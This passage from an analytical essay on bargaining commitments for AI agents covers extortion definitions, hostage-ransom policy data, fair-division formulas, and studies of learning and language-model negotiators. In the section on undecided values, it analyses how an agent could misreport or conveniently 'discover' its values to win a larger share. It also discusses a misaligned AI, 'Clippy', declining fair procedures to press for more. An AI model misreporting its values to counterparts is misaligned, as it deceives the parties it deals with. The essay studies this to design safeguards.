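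We could try to define extortion by its structure instead. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies games in which players make binding commitments in a fixed order. It uses "extortion" for any combination of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available given the earlier ones. In one of the paper's games, each player would normally get 2. The column player can instead commit to an action that leaves both with 0 unless the row player switches rows. The row player then does best to switch and gets 1, while the column player gets 3.

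That looks like extortion in the everyday sense, but Harrenstein and colleagues' definition also covers cases that look nothing like it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The best conditional commitment for whoever commits first is to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect otherwise. The other then cooperates, and both get 2 instead of 1. This counts as extortion under their definition, though nobody would want to refuse it. Their concept is useful for studying whether committing early is advantageous, but it doesn't identify the demands an agent should resist.

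The rule lacks a baseline, or an account of what the other side would have done if it hadn't been trying to extract a concession. Baumann defines extortion as threatening to leave someone worse off than under a "default option" unless they hand over resources. In trade, both sides end up better off than under the default. He admits that the notion is vague and suggests that the default could be defined as what the other side would have done if it were simply maximizing its own utility.

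This handles Alice's button well, because she would never press it for its own sake. The case of a large retailer is less clear. Suppose it could buy from a supplier at $105 or from the next cheapest at $110, but it demands a price of $100. The supplier refuses, and the retailer pays $110 elsewhere so that other suppliers will learn to give way. If the baseline is no contract, the retailer has taken nothing from the supplier and is just bargaining hard. But a retailer with no reputation to build would have bought at $105, and if that is the baseline, the refusal is a costly act meant to hurt the supplier. The supplier has to choose a baseline before it can apply a rule against extortion.

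Baumann gives the harder case of laws, found in many legal systems, that punish people who fail to help someone in an emergency. A pure egoist would not help by default, so the threat of punishment is technically extortion. Yet the average person benefits from such laws, and most people regard them as legitimate. Baumann suggests that we may really object to mechanisms that make the average agent worse off than they would be without them. This criterion fits our intuitions better, but an undecided agent can't easily use it. To judge whether a mechanism makes agents worse off, it needs to know what is good for them, including itself.

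The agent's values also affect what counts as harm. Suppose the rival that shares the forest with the agent says it will cut down the trees on its own land unless the agent hands over five square kilometres of the disputed strip. The felling severely harms an agent that values preservation, but it does no harm to one that values only growth, so in that case there is no extortion to refuse. The physical baseline suggested earlier covers only the land that the agent can use, so the agent can't work out from it how much land is worth giving up to prevent the felling.

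To classify the demand, the agent must also know what the rival wants. If the rival would profit from the timber, it is giving a warning in Parfit's sense, and the five square kilometres would compensate it for giving up that profit. Conservation groups make deals like this. If felling would cost the rival more than the timber is worth, it is making a threat. But the rival can present a threat as a warning by claiming to want the timber, and once it learns that the agent will compensate it for leaving trees standing, it may buy logging equipment to make the claim more convincing.

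The agent can therefore state a rule against extortion before it settles its values. The rule will work well in cases like Alice's, where nobody doubts that the act is harmful or that the threatener has no other reason to do it, but in many important disputes at least one of these points is in doubt.

### A classifier that can be revised

Kokotajlo later suggested a remedy that takes some of this into account. An agent would choose by expected utility, but under a near-absolute constraint against being exploited. A classifier would estimate how far taking each action would amount to the agent's being exploited, and the agent would avoid any action that scored too high. The agent could learn to recognize extortion from examples, as people do, without needing a definition.

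He himself worried that a clever adversary might find demands that should count as exploitation but get past the classifier. He also worried that the classifier might be clumsy and make the agent lose more in missed opportunities than it would have lost to exploitation. He thought the first problem might be manageable. If the agent finds out that an adversary has studied a simulation of it to find a loophole, it can treat that as a sign of exploitation.

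Lost opportunities could be serious even with an accurate classifier, because most offers are honest. Suppose 5 out of 100 offers are extortionate, and the classifier catches all 5 but also wrongly flags one in ten honest offers. The agent turns down 9 or 10 good deals to avoid 5 bad ones. It would do better without the classifier unless preventing an act of extortion is worth much more than making an ordinary deal.

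The version that can change suits an undecided agent best. Kokotajlo compared it to a constitution that is a living document. Moral and philosophical reasoning could lead the agent to revise the classifier, but the agent would apply the existing classifier to that reasoning too, so that nobody could talk it into a revision they could exploit. This improves on the deliberation module discussed earlier, which was open to any argument a rival put to it. An agent that came to value preservation could add felling a neighbour's trees to its list of harms, but the classifier could block a revision suggested by someone who stood to gain from it.

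But a classifier that screens its own revisions can also block corrections to its mistakes. If it wrongly treats any offer below half as exploitation, it will also treat an argument for accepting 45 per cent in some cases as attempted exploitation, even if the argument is sound and came from the agent's own reflection. Loosening the screen for arguments about the classifier would let such corrections through, but it would also admit manipulative arguments that a rival had prepared in advance. The agent needs a way to distinguish the two, which is about as hard as the original problem.

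Another researcher in the same discussion raised a more basic objection. The constraint protects an agent from rivals who respond to incentives, but in a commitment race some rivals may no longer do so. They may have committed to harsh demands because of the expected gains, and adopted their own constraint against backing down. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said that a rock can't be exploited, and neither can an agent that never gives in, since exploitation means the exploiter benefits. But a rival might still make such an agent suffer terribly while gaining nothing from it. In the terms used above, a perfect classifier eliminates the payments, fD, and leaves the agent with f′qL, which could be larger.

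Kokotajlo was nonetheless fairly optimistic. He expects many agents to have evolved or learned defences of this kind, so bullies would waste resources and perhaps have everyone unite against them. If so, few agents would commit to bullying, and f′ would be low. His critic doubted that such asymmetries favour fair-minded agents strongly enough to solve the problem. Data exist on people who take hostages, though not on conflict between such agents.

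### Was the rule kept?

The United States has the best known policy against paying ransoms to terrorists. Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in 1972, describes the policy's origins in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this, the group murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer to one question became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

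The government has not always followed this policy, which makes its deterrent effect harder to judge. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to obtain the release of Americans held in Lebanon. The policy has also only ever bound the federal government. Families and companies may pay ransoms, and other governments have made concessions to free American hostages. Kidnappers may ignore these distinctions and notice only that someone usually pays.

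Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differ in how often they concede. Jenkins gives their figures for the share of cases that ended in a concession:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
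| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from countries with a reputation for paying. Some of these concessions came from other governments, but kidnappers had little reason to care who made them. After 2001, the American rate fell by more than half. Even then, in known cases, kidnappers of people from countries that reportedly pay were only about twice as likely to win a concession as kidnappers of Americans. So the data compare governments that sometimes concede with governments that concede less often, rather than governments that pay with governments that ignore threats.

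Some governments have tried to make refusal compulsory. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a while. Jenkins reports that the bans had little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may just drive negotiations underground and make criminals of the hostages' families. More recently, governments have applied the idea to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A 2021 North Carolina law forbids state agencies and local governments to pay the attackers or communicate with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.

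Such a ban is a firmer commitment than a presidential statement, because an official who pays a ransom breaks the law. There is little evidence that it deters attackers. Even if attacks on Florida's counties fell, it would be hard to credit the ban, since many attackers break into whatever system is vulnerable and learn afterwards who owns it.

### Did it deter?

A kidnapper who can't expect a ransom from Americans should prefer other victims. Jenkins accepts this logic but lists several ways it can fail. Kidnappers may not know about the policy of refusing ransom, may not believe it, or may not care. Publicity can be enough of a reward, and some groups murder hostages to attract recruits. Others make demands of a government that does concede.

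Counts of kidnappings don't show whether refusing to yield deters kidnappers, because nobody knows how many people would have been kidnapped under a different policy. Jenkins cites a database that records 356 kidnappings of Americans by terrorists between 1970 and 2016, against 149 for the British, 143 for the French and 108 for the Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, top the list. But in many places abroad Americans outnumber French people, and the United States has more enemies.

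Brandt and colleagues tried to estimate this with a changepoint model, which identifies dates when the average number of kidnappings per month shifts. They then related the shifts to the kidnappers' success in earlier negotiations. For 2001–2013, they found that such successes encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the range was 26 to 57 per cent. The smaller effect over the longer period is consistent with the United States having kept its own rule poorly before 2001, though much else changed in that year. Sandler said in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a news release from his university, that Americans will be the most popular target even if their government refuses to concede, but would be "No. 1 plus" if it conceded.

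Two other studies reached a different conclusion. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British, and the study found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, whose 2015 study Jenkins summarizes, likewise found little sign that jihadist groups select victims by nationality. There was no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, though the press often accuses France of paying ransoms.

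The disagreement is partly about what kidnappers know. If they grab any foreigner they come across and learn his nationality later, his government's policy can't influence their choice of victim. It could still influence the total number of kidnappings, since a group that has just received a large ransom has the money and motive to continue. The evidence for this effect seems stronger. In Brazil the government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), an analysis of 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, found that the share of successful negotiations affects later terrorism, but not linearly. The harm done by one more concession therefore depends on how many there have already been.

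Refusal may also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, it was better protected, but guerrillas turned to corporate executives, whose employers paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organizations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnappings for ransom are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

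Refusal is much more clearly bad for the hostages. New America reports that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25 per cent of the Americans and 33 per cent of the British. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while none of its four American hostages there survived. Hatred of the United States explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it, as Loertscher and Milton observe that jihadists regard France in much the same way and release far more of its citizens.

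We can combine these figures into a rough version of the deterrence inequality. On the highest estimate, which is the most favourable to refusal, conceding leads to 187 kidnappings for every 100 under a policy of refusal. If jihadists fail to free 19 per cent of hostages whose governments concede and 75 per cent of those whose governments refuse, about 36 hostages are not freed under concession and 75 are not freed under refusal. Refusal would have to cut kidnappings by about three quarters to leave as few hostages unfreed as conceding does, but this estimate suggests that it cuts them by slightly less than half.

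This calculation is crude because it treats the whole gap in survival as an effect of policy and leaves out the people whom terrorists will kill with the ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. A government that gives full weight to those future victims, most of whom will be foreigners, may reasonably refuse to pay, while one that cares only about its own citizens may decide to pay based on the same figures. Even in the field with the most evidence, then, whether to refuse depends on whose lives matter and how much, which an undecided agent has not settled.

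France's experience suggests that further harm can follow when a known payer starts to refuse. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its data came after that attempt. France also kept paying in some cases, including to the Islamic State in 2014, so kidnappers still had a reason to take French hostages.

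An agent can lose a lot during such a transition. Under the earlier numbers, with L at 5, an agent that refuses to pay but is still threatened as often as a payer loses 1.25 per period, compared with 0.5 if it paid. Once rivals believe the policy, the agent does better than a payer by 0.375 per period, so each year of disbelief takes two years of successful deterrence to make up. If the agent adopts the rule for a fixed term of twenty years, as the previous section suggested, and rivals take more than about seven of those years to believe it, the agent would have lost less by continuing to pay.

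## Committing to a rule of fair division

An agent that refuses extortion still has to share the gains from ordinary deals. A rule of fair division covers those deals, and the agent can apply it to whatever values it eventually settles on. But there are several reasonable formulas, and under most of them the agent's share depends on a report of its values that rivals can't check.

### Two formulas and their axioms

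Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a pie, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's share is x and Ben's is 1 − x. Ana values pie in proportion to its size, so her utility is x. Ben's utility is √(1 − x), so each further slice is worth less to him than the one before. For example, a quarter of the pie is worth half as much to him as the whole.

The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximizes

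(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. Both d's are zero here, so we maximize x√(1 − x). The maximum is at x = 2/3, and Ana gets 0.667 of the pie.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for:

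(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Here m₁ is the most that the first party could get from any agreement that leaves the second no worse off than at the disagreement point, and m₂ is the equivalent for the second party. Ana and Ben could each get the whole pie, so m₁ and m₂ are both 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore satisfies x = √(1 − x), and Ana gets 0.618 of the pie.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare such formulas by the axioms they satisfy. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas are both efficient, meaning that no other agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other, and impartial, meaning that swapping the parties' names just swaps their payoffs. Under both, multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the agreement. Maximizing the sum of utilities lacks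 this last property. That method gives Ana 0.75 of the pie, but if Ben doubles all his utility numbers, he gets the whole pie. Under Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ben can't gain just by claiming to care more intensely.

The two solutions differ on a fourth axiom. Ruling out agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the Nash solution. If a law forbids Ana from taking more than 80 per cent of the pie, her Nash share is still 0.667. Her Kalai-Smorodinsky share falls from 0.618 to 0.54, because the most she could get has fallen.

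The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead satisfies a monotonicity axiom, under which a party never loses from an improvement in what it could get. Suppose that, in a different problem, Ana and Ben can choose any mixture of three agreements, with utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Both solutions give each of them 0.75. Now suppose the third agreement is replaced with (1, 0.7). For any given utility for Ana, Ben can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution becomes (1, 0.7), which lowers Ben's utility from 0.75 to 0.7, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 0.77.

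For two parties, each formula is the only one that satisfies the three shared axioms and its own fourth axiom, so no formula satisfies all five. An agent has to decide which of the two remaining axioms matters more to it, and reasonable agents could differ. If Ana has committed to the Nash solution and Ben to Kalai-Smorodinsky, she claims 0.667 of the pie and he claims 0.382. Their claims total 1.049, which exceeds the pie by less than 5 per cent, but they lose all of it if neither gives way.

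### Shares that depend on undecided values

Suppose an undecided agent divides a pie with a rival whose utility is 1 − x, where x is the agent's share. The agent has two candidates for its values. Under one, each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so its utility is x. Under the other, it has a modest project that benefits most from the first units, so its utility is √x. It could also report an even mixture of the two, ½x + ½√x.

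| Utility the agent reports | Nash share | Kalai-Smorodinsky share |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| √x | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The agent loses little here by reporting its uncertainty honestly. If it waited until it had made up its mind and then reported truthfully, it would get a Nash share of either 0.5 or 0.33, for an average of 0.417. By reporting the mixture now, it gets 0.41. However, the mixture depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Both candidates assign 1 to the whole pie, but if the agent thought the modest project ten times as important, its share would fall to about 0.35. Rescaling one of the candidates changes the Nash solution, even though rescaling the agent's final utility function would not.

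The agent's choice of formula also affects its share. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the agent at least as much as Nash under every report in the table. The agent would therefore benefit from announcing, before it settles anything else, that it favors monotonicity on principle, which supports that formula, and the rival would benefit from announcing that it rejects monotonicity.

The larger problem is that the agent has an incentive to "discover" that its values are linear. If reflection favours √x but the agent reports x, its Nash share rises from a third to a half, which is about 22 per cent better even judged by √x. It can't increase its share further by exaggerating the shape of its utility, at least if agreements can include lotteries, as Nash assumed. An agent that claimed a utility of x², so that half the pie was worth only a quarter as much as the whole, would get a coin toss for the entire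 pie, which is still half on average. But it can also gain by claiming to be fairly happy without an agreement. If its utility is linear and it says that failure to agree is worth 0.2 to it, perhaps because it has come to appreciate land that nobody uses, its Nash share rises to 0.6.

This can happen without a deliberate lie, because the agent chooses which arguments to examine and when to stop, and it may find the profitable conclusion a little more persuasive. The rival sees only the conclusion and has good reason to distrust it. The rival can safely believe a report of √x, because making that report leaves the agent worse off, but it learns almost nothing from a report of x, which both kinds of agent would make.

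This also affects whether the rival will agree to the formula. If it settles now on the mixture, it gets 0.59. If it agrees to wait for the agent's conclusions and expects the agent to report linear values whatever it concludes, it gets 0.5. So the rival would rather settle immediately, and it can't distinguish an agent that sincerely wants more time to think from one that wants time to prepare a better claim.

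### Keeping the report honest or harmless

The agent could remove the incentive by dividing resources instead of utilities. Under equal shares, it gets half the resources regardless of what it concludes about its values. But this gives up the main advantage of a bargaining solution, that it accounts for differences in what the parties want. Suppose the agent and its rival are dividing a timber forest and a wetland. If the rival cares only about timber and the agent turns out to care only about the wetland, equal shares leave each with half of what it could have had. They can trade afterwards, provided the agent knows by then what it wants.

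Alternatively, the agent could fix its reported utility function now and promise to bargain by it whatever it later concludes. The rival then no longer has to worry that the agent will claim to discover new values that improve its bargaining position. But the agent may end up with things it doesn't value. Suppose it reports that the forest and the wetland are equally valuable, while the rival puts 60 per cent of the value on the forest and 40 per cent on the wetland. The Nash solution gives the whole forest to the rival and the whole wetland to the agent. If the agent later decides that only timber matters, it has nothing of value. An equal share of both would have guaranteed it half the total value by either its reported or its later values. In this case the fixed report adds risk for the agent, and all of the expected gain goes to the rival.

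The third option is to leave the calculation to a later protocol, as Clifton proposed for disagreements about the world. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can deliberate together about which axioms to adopt. This could resolve a dispute over whether to use the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, since each side can examine the other's arguments. Deliberation helps less with the reported values, because the agent still supplies them and benefits more from some answers than others. The protocol would need some way to inspect how the agent reached its conclusions.

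Equal division of resources seems the best default for an undecided agent. The agent could then let later reports of its values change the division only where both sides gain. A false report could still win the agent too large a share of those gains, but the rival would risk much less by agreeing. The parties would still have to agree on how to measure the resources, which was already difficult in the forest dispute.

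### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A rule of fair division also has to specify what the agent does when the other side offers less. Accepting encourages more low offers, but if the agent always refuses, both sides lose the whole deal even when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed something in between. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. Full cooperation gives the two players (12, 12) and constant defection gives (8, 8). A rival that reads the agent's code might offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, for a result of (9, 14). The agent should refuse, because otherwise every rival that can read its code will offer the same. But if the rival sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, the agent can accept something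 like (10, 11). Both players then get less than they would at (12, 12), so nobody has a reason to adopt a slanted idea of fairness to get such a deal.

In general, each side prepares a list of outcomes that begins with what it considers fair. Each step down the list is worse for that side and slightly worse for the other. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the lists should meet above the disagreement point. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version, where each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

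Yudkowsky later described a version that uses probabilities, which is easier to apply when there are no intermediate deals. A proposer offers a responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder thinks $5 each is fair. If he is offered less, he accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better on average by offering $5.

| Offer | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
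|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

If he refused every offer below $5, he would get nothing from any of them. By accepting a $4 offer some of the time, he gets $3.33 from it on average, and the proposer still gains nothing by offering less than $5.

Under the rule, Ana and Ben lose much less from their quarrel, because they fail to agree only about one time in fourteen. Ben thinks Ana should get 0.618 and she demands 0.667, so he accepts with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or about 93 per cent.

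But the proposer may sincerely believe that she is due $6, perhaps because she did more of the work. If the responder believes that an even split is fair, he still refuses her offer one time in six, and both then get nothing. On average she gets $5 and he gets $3.33, so together they lose $1.67 over a $1 difference in what they think is fair. They would have had $6 and $4 if both had held her view, or $5 each if both had held his. In repeated dealings they might learn to agree, but if the responder revises his idea of fairness after many refusals, the proposer has a reason to keep making low offers.

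A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each player what the *other* thinks he should have. The proposer would get $5 and the responder $4, and they would lose only $1. This is better for the responder and no worse for the proposer. But the proposer would get $5 whatever she said the responder deserved, so she could say he deserves $1 and lose nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, any such claim costs her something, though the amount can be very small.

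An undecided agent can apply Yudkowsky's rule before it settles its values, as long as it has a physical standard of fairness. It needs to know what the *rival* gains from each outcome. If the rival gets G when the agent accepts, D when it refuses, and F in a fair deal, the agent should accept with a probability just under

(F − D)/(G − D).

In the forest dispute, the rival wanted 60 square kilometres, would have 37.8 usable after the fire, and would get 50 under equal shares. If the rival cares only about land, the agent should accept its demand with a probability just under 12.2/22.2, or 55 per cent. That leaves a 45 per cent chance that the rival burns a tenth of the forest. An agent that turns out to value preservation may regret taking that risk, just as it may regret refusing outright.

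Yudkowsky doesn't say what is fair. He assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome, and notes that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly. His proposal limits the damage from disagreements about fairness and leaves the agent to choose its own standard.

Rivals may also decline to take part. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they have no procedure for handling incompatible demands. If Clippy agrees to such a procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a very costly conflict and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins, but to trust that promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise.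 DiGiovanni also points out that the fair policy, like a refusal to yield to extortion, deters only rivals who choose their demands in response to it. Some rivals may have committed to punishing this notion of fairness.

### Changing the disagreement point

So far we've taken the disagreement point as given. In practice a party can often make it worse for the other side, and under most formulas this gives that party a larger share. One example is the coco value (short for cooperative-competitive), which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed for games in which players can pay each other. Each player starts with half of the largest total the two could earn together. The formula then imagines a fight in which each player tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and transfers half of the winning margin from the loser's share to the winner's.

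In Baumann's example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. Their largest total is $20,000, so the formula first gives each of them $10,000. In the imaginary fight, Alice destroys Bob's money and ends up $9,500 ahead of him. The formula therefore moves half of that lead, $4,750, from Bob to Alice, even though she never actually destroys anything. An agent that committed to this formula would be paying for threats while believing that it was dividing fairly.

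Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, traces the fault to the innocent-looking axiom that having more options should never reduce a player's payoff. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel gets a good result, because any sensible opponent swerves. If he acquires a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that he swerve sometimes. If we insist that new options can't hurt a player, we have to treat a threat he chose to make as if he'd had no alternative.

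Diffractor's first remedy is to accept only disagreement points that the parties would carry out if talks broke down. Each side's fallback must be its best response to the other's, given any random signal they both observe. The parties then split the gains over that point equally. Pressing the button would cost Alice $500, so she wouldn't press it if talks failed. The disagreement point is therefore $10,000 each, and Bob owes her nothing. However, many games have several such points. In Chicken, either driver could swerve while the other drives straight, or a coin toss could decide who swerves, and each driver prefers a different fallback. A reader of the post added that this method gives agents a further incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, because their preferences help determine the fallback. An undecided agent could make such a change more easily than most.

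Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), which replaces the imaginary fight with two imaginary games. In one, Alice moves first. She chooses an action and pays Bob just enough to respond in the way that maximizes their total payoff rather than his own. She keeps the rest of the total that her action makes possible. If they could have earned more by coordinating fully, Bob also gets the difference. In the other game, the roles are reversed. Each player's ROSE value is the average of their payoffs in the two games.

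Pressing the button doesn't help Alice in either game. If she has the initiative and leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000, and she must leave Bob the $10,000 he could have anyway. If she presses it, she doesn't have to leave him anything, but the total falls to $9,500. So she leaves it alone, and both keep their $10,000. The same would be true if pressing the button were free.

The protection is weaker against damage that depends on what Bob does. Suppose Bob can farm alone and earn $10 while Alice gets nothing, or work for her and earn $2 while she gets $6. By the ROSE value, Bob gets all $10. Now Alice learns to spoil his crop without affecting the work he would do for her. With the initiative, she can threaten the crop and secure $6 for herself. Without it she gets nothing, so her ROSE value is $3. The threat gains her $3, but she would gain no more by finding a way to make Bob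 suffer ten times as much. Under the coco value, a crueller threat of this kind could gain her more.

The resistance to threats can also produce odd prices. A reader described a baker who will throw away a loaf if he doesn't sell it. He loses nothing by handing it over, so under the ROSE value he gets about a cent and the customer gets nearly all the benefit. A baker who expects this should agree on a price before he buys the flour.

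When the parties can't pay each other, Diffractor's method uses an imaginary currency whose exchange rates depend on the agreement being considered. It gives Ana 0.556 in the original division with Ben. In our other example, the method is also less sensitive to reported values, which is an advantage for an agent whose reports nobody can verify. Against the rival with linear utility, the undecided agent gets 0.50 if it reports x, 0.48 if it reports the even mixture and 0.44 if it reports √x. Its gain from reporting x when its values are √x is a third of what it would be under Nash.

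But the ROSE value adds another formula to disagree about. If Ana insists on Nash and Ben on ROSE, their claims add up to 111.1% of the pie. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, and Diffractor's best suggestion for choosing between them is to bargain again over the choice. Diffractor presented the work as unfinished, but an agent could adopt its main lesson without committing to the rest. That lesson is that a threat shouldn't count in the division if the threatener would have no reason to carry it out.

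### What happens when agents hold different norms

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents with different fairness norms would fail to cooperate. They used a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the highest total, both choosing S is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between those two outcomes does best by Nash's formula.

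The researchers trained agents separately, then paired agents that had not trained together. They used two bargaining games, this one and a more complex one in which agents move around a grid collecting coins, and two games with a single obvious way to cooperate. In the latter two, the new pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a norm and much worse when their norms differed. Some agents in the coin game also mistook a different norm for cheating and punished it.

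In the coin game, pairs with a shared norm scored 0.82 or 0.95 on a scale where 0 is failure and 1 is the best possible result by one of the norms. When one agent maximized the total and the other also penalized inequality, the pair scored 0.12 with the roles one way round and 0.92 with them reversed, so conflicting norms don't always cause failure. The agents were small networks in artificial games. The researchers assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, so the failures can't have come from hidden or misreported preferences.

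The researchers then built agents that could switch norms. Each agent starts with one norm from its list and checks whether its partner is following a different one. If so, it picks again from the list. It punishes its partner only when no norm on the list explains the partner's behaviour. Cooperation improved considerably even when only one of the two agents could switch norms, and pairs failed to cooperate only if their lists had no norm in common.

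Their flexibility also made agents exploitable. One that would accept either norm ended up following its partner's whenever the partner had only one. An undecided agent may be exploitable in the same way, since it has no firm view of which formula is right. But it can limit the loss by committing to a short list of acceptable formulas. If Ana will accept either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, the worst she can get from a partner who insists on one of them is 0.618 instead of 0.667. She does better by being flexible whenever she thinks there is more than about a 7 per cent chance that her partner will insist on Kalai-Smorodinsky. She shouldn't extend the list to every formula that somebody might call fair, because a rival could then invent one to suit itself.

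Language models pick up bargaining habits in training, and recent studies suggest that these habits resemble fairness but don't amount to a rule. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents based on GPT-4o, and agents that used Bayesian statistics in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents gained the most. The GPT-4o agents could match people's gains, but they made concessions to get their offers accepted, while people tended to trade within limits set by fairness. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well bargain differently.

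*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews other work and reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues traced language models' fairness in bargaining to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi found more violations of fairness when prompts aggressively pushed models to maximize their rewards. Enforcement by a third party helped only partly. Lewis and colleagues had earlier found that further training to maximize rewards destroyed the balance between the two sides in a negotiation game. Other studies found that carefully ordered training could largely restore it, and that some markets favour agents that split evenly. The review concludes that developers can't rely on training alone and should add a mechanism that enforces fairness whenever the model bargains.

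That conclusion is probably right for an agent that wants rivals to rely on its rule. A model that tends to be fair because people in its training data were fair isn't committed to fairness, and its developer may later train the tendency away to get better deals. A habit of conceding is worse. In the $10 game, a model that habitually concedes to reach agreement would accept $4 every time, and a proposer who noticed this would try $3.

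## Matching what rivals offer or do

A bargainer that concedes out of habit teaches its rivals to offer less. Under conditional matching, an agent instead concedes, contributes or holds back only to the extent that the other side does. If the rival gives up b, the agent gives up

a = min(A, kb),

where k is an exchange rate between the two sides' concessions and A is the most the agent is willing to give.

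Suppose two countries overfish the same sea with thirty boats each. The agent announces that it will retire one boat for every boat the rival retires, up to ten, so k is 1 and A is 10. It can apply the rule just by counting boats, because the trigger is the rival's conduct. The rule also does fairly well on acceptance. Smaller fleets let the fish recover, which suits both an agent that wants the fish to live and one that wants large catches in ten years. The rule doesn't suit an agent that turns out to want as many fish as possible this year, but the cap limits how much that agent can lose.

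The choice of k depends on the agent's values. Suppose the agent has no boats, only three drilling rigs that pollute the same water, and the rival offers to retire ten boats. The agent might gladly close all three rigs in return if it ends up caring about fish, but even one may be too many if it ends up caring about fuel. Matching in kind avoids this problem by setting k to 1, but it works only when both sides have the same sort of thing to give. Even then, the agent needs some idea of what the rival would have done anyway, because the rival may retire ten rotten boats that it was about to scrap.

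Two agents that only match each other may never start. If each commits to retiring exactly as many boats as the other, both rules are satisfied when each retires ten, but also when neither retires any. At least one of them has to offer something unconditionally. For example, if each retires two boats regardless, plus half as many as the other retires in total, each ends up retiring four.

### Programs that read each other

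In a single encounter there is no later round in which to respond, so the agent has to make its choice depend on a choice the rival is making at the same time. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs could do this. Each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the program that secures cooperation. In words, it is:

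*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

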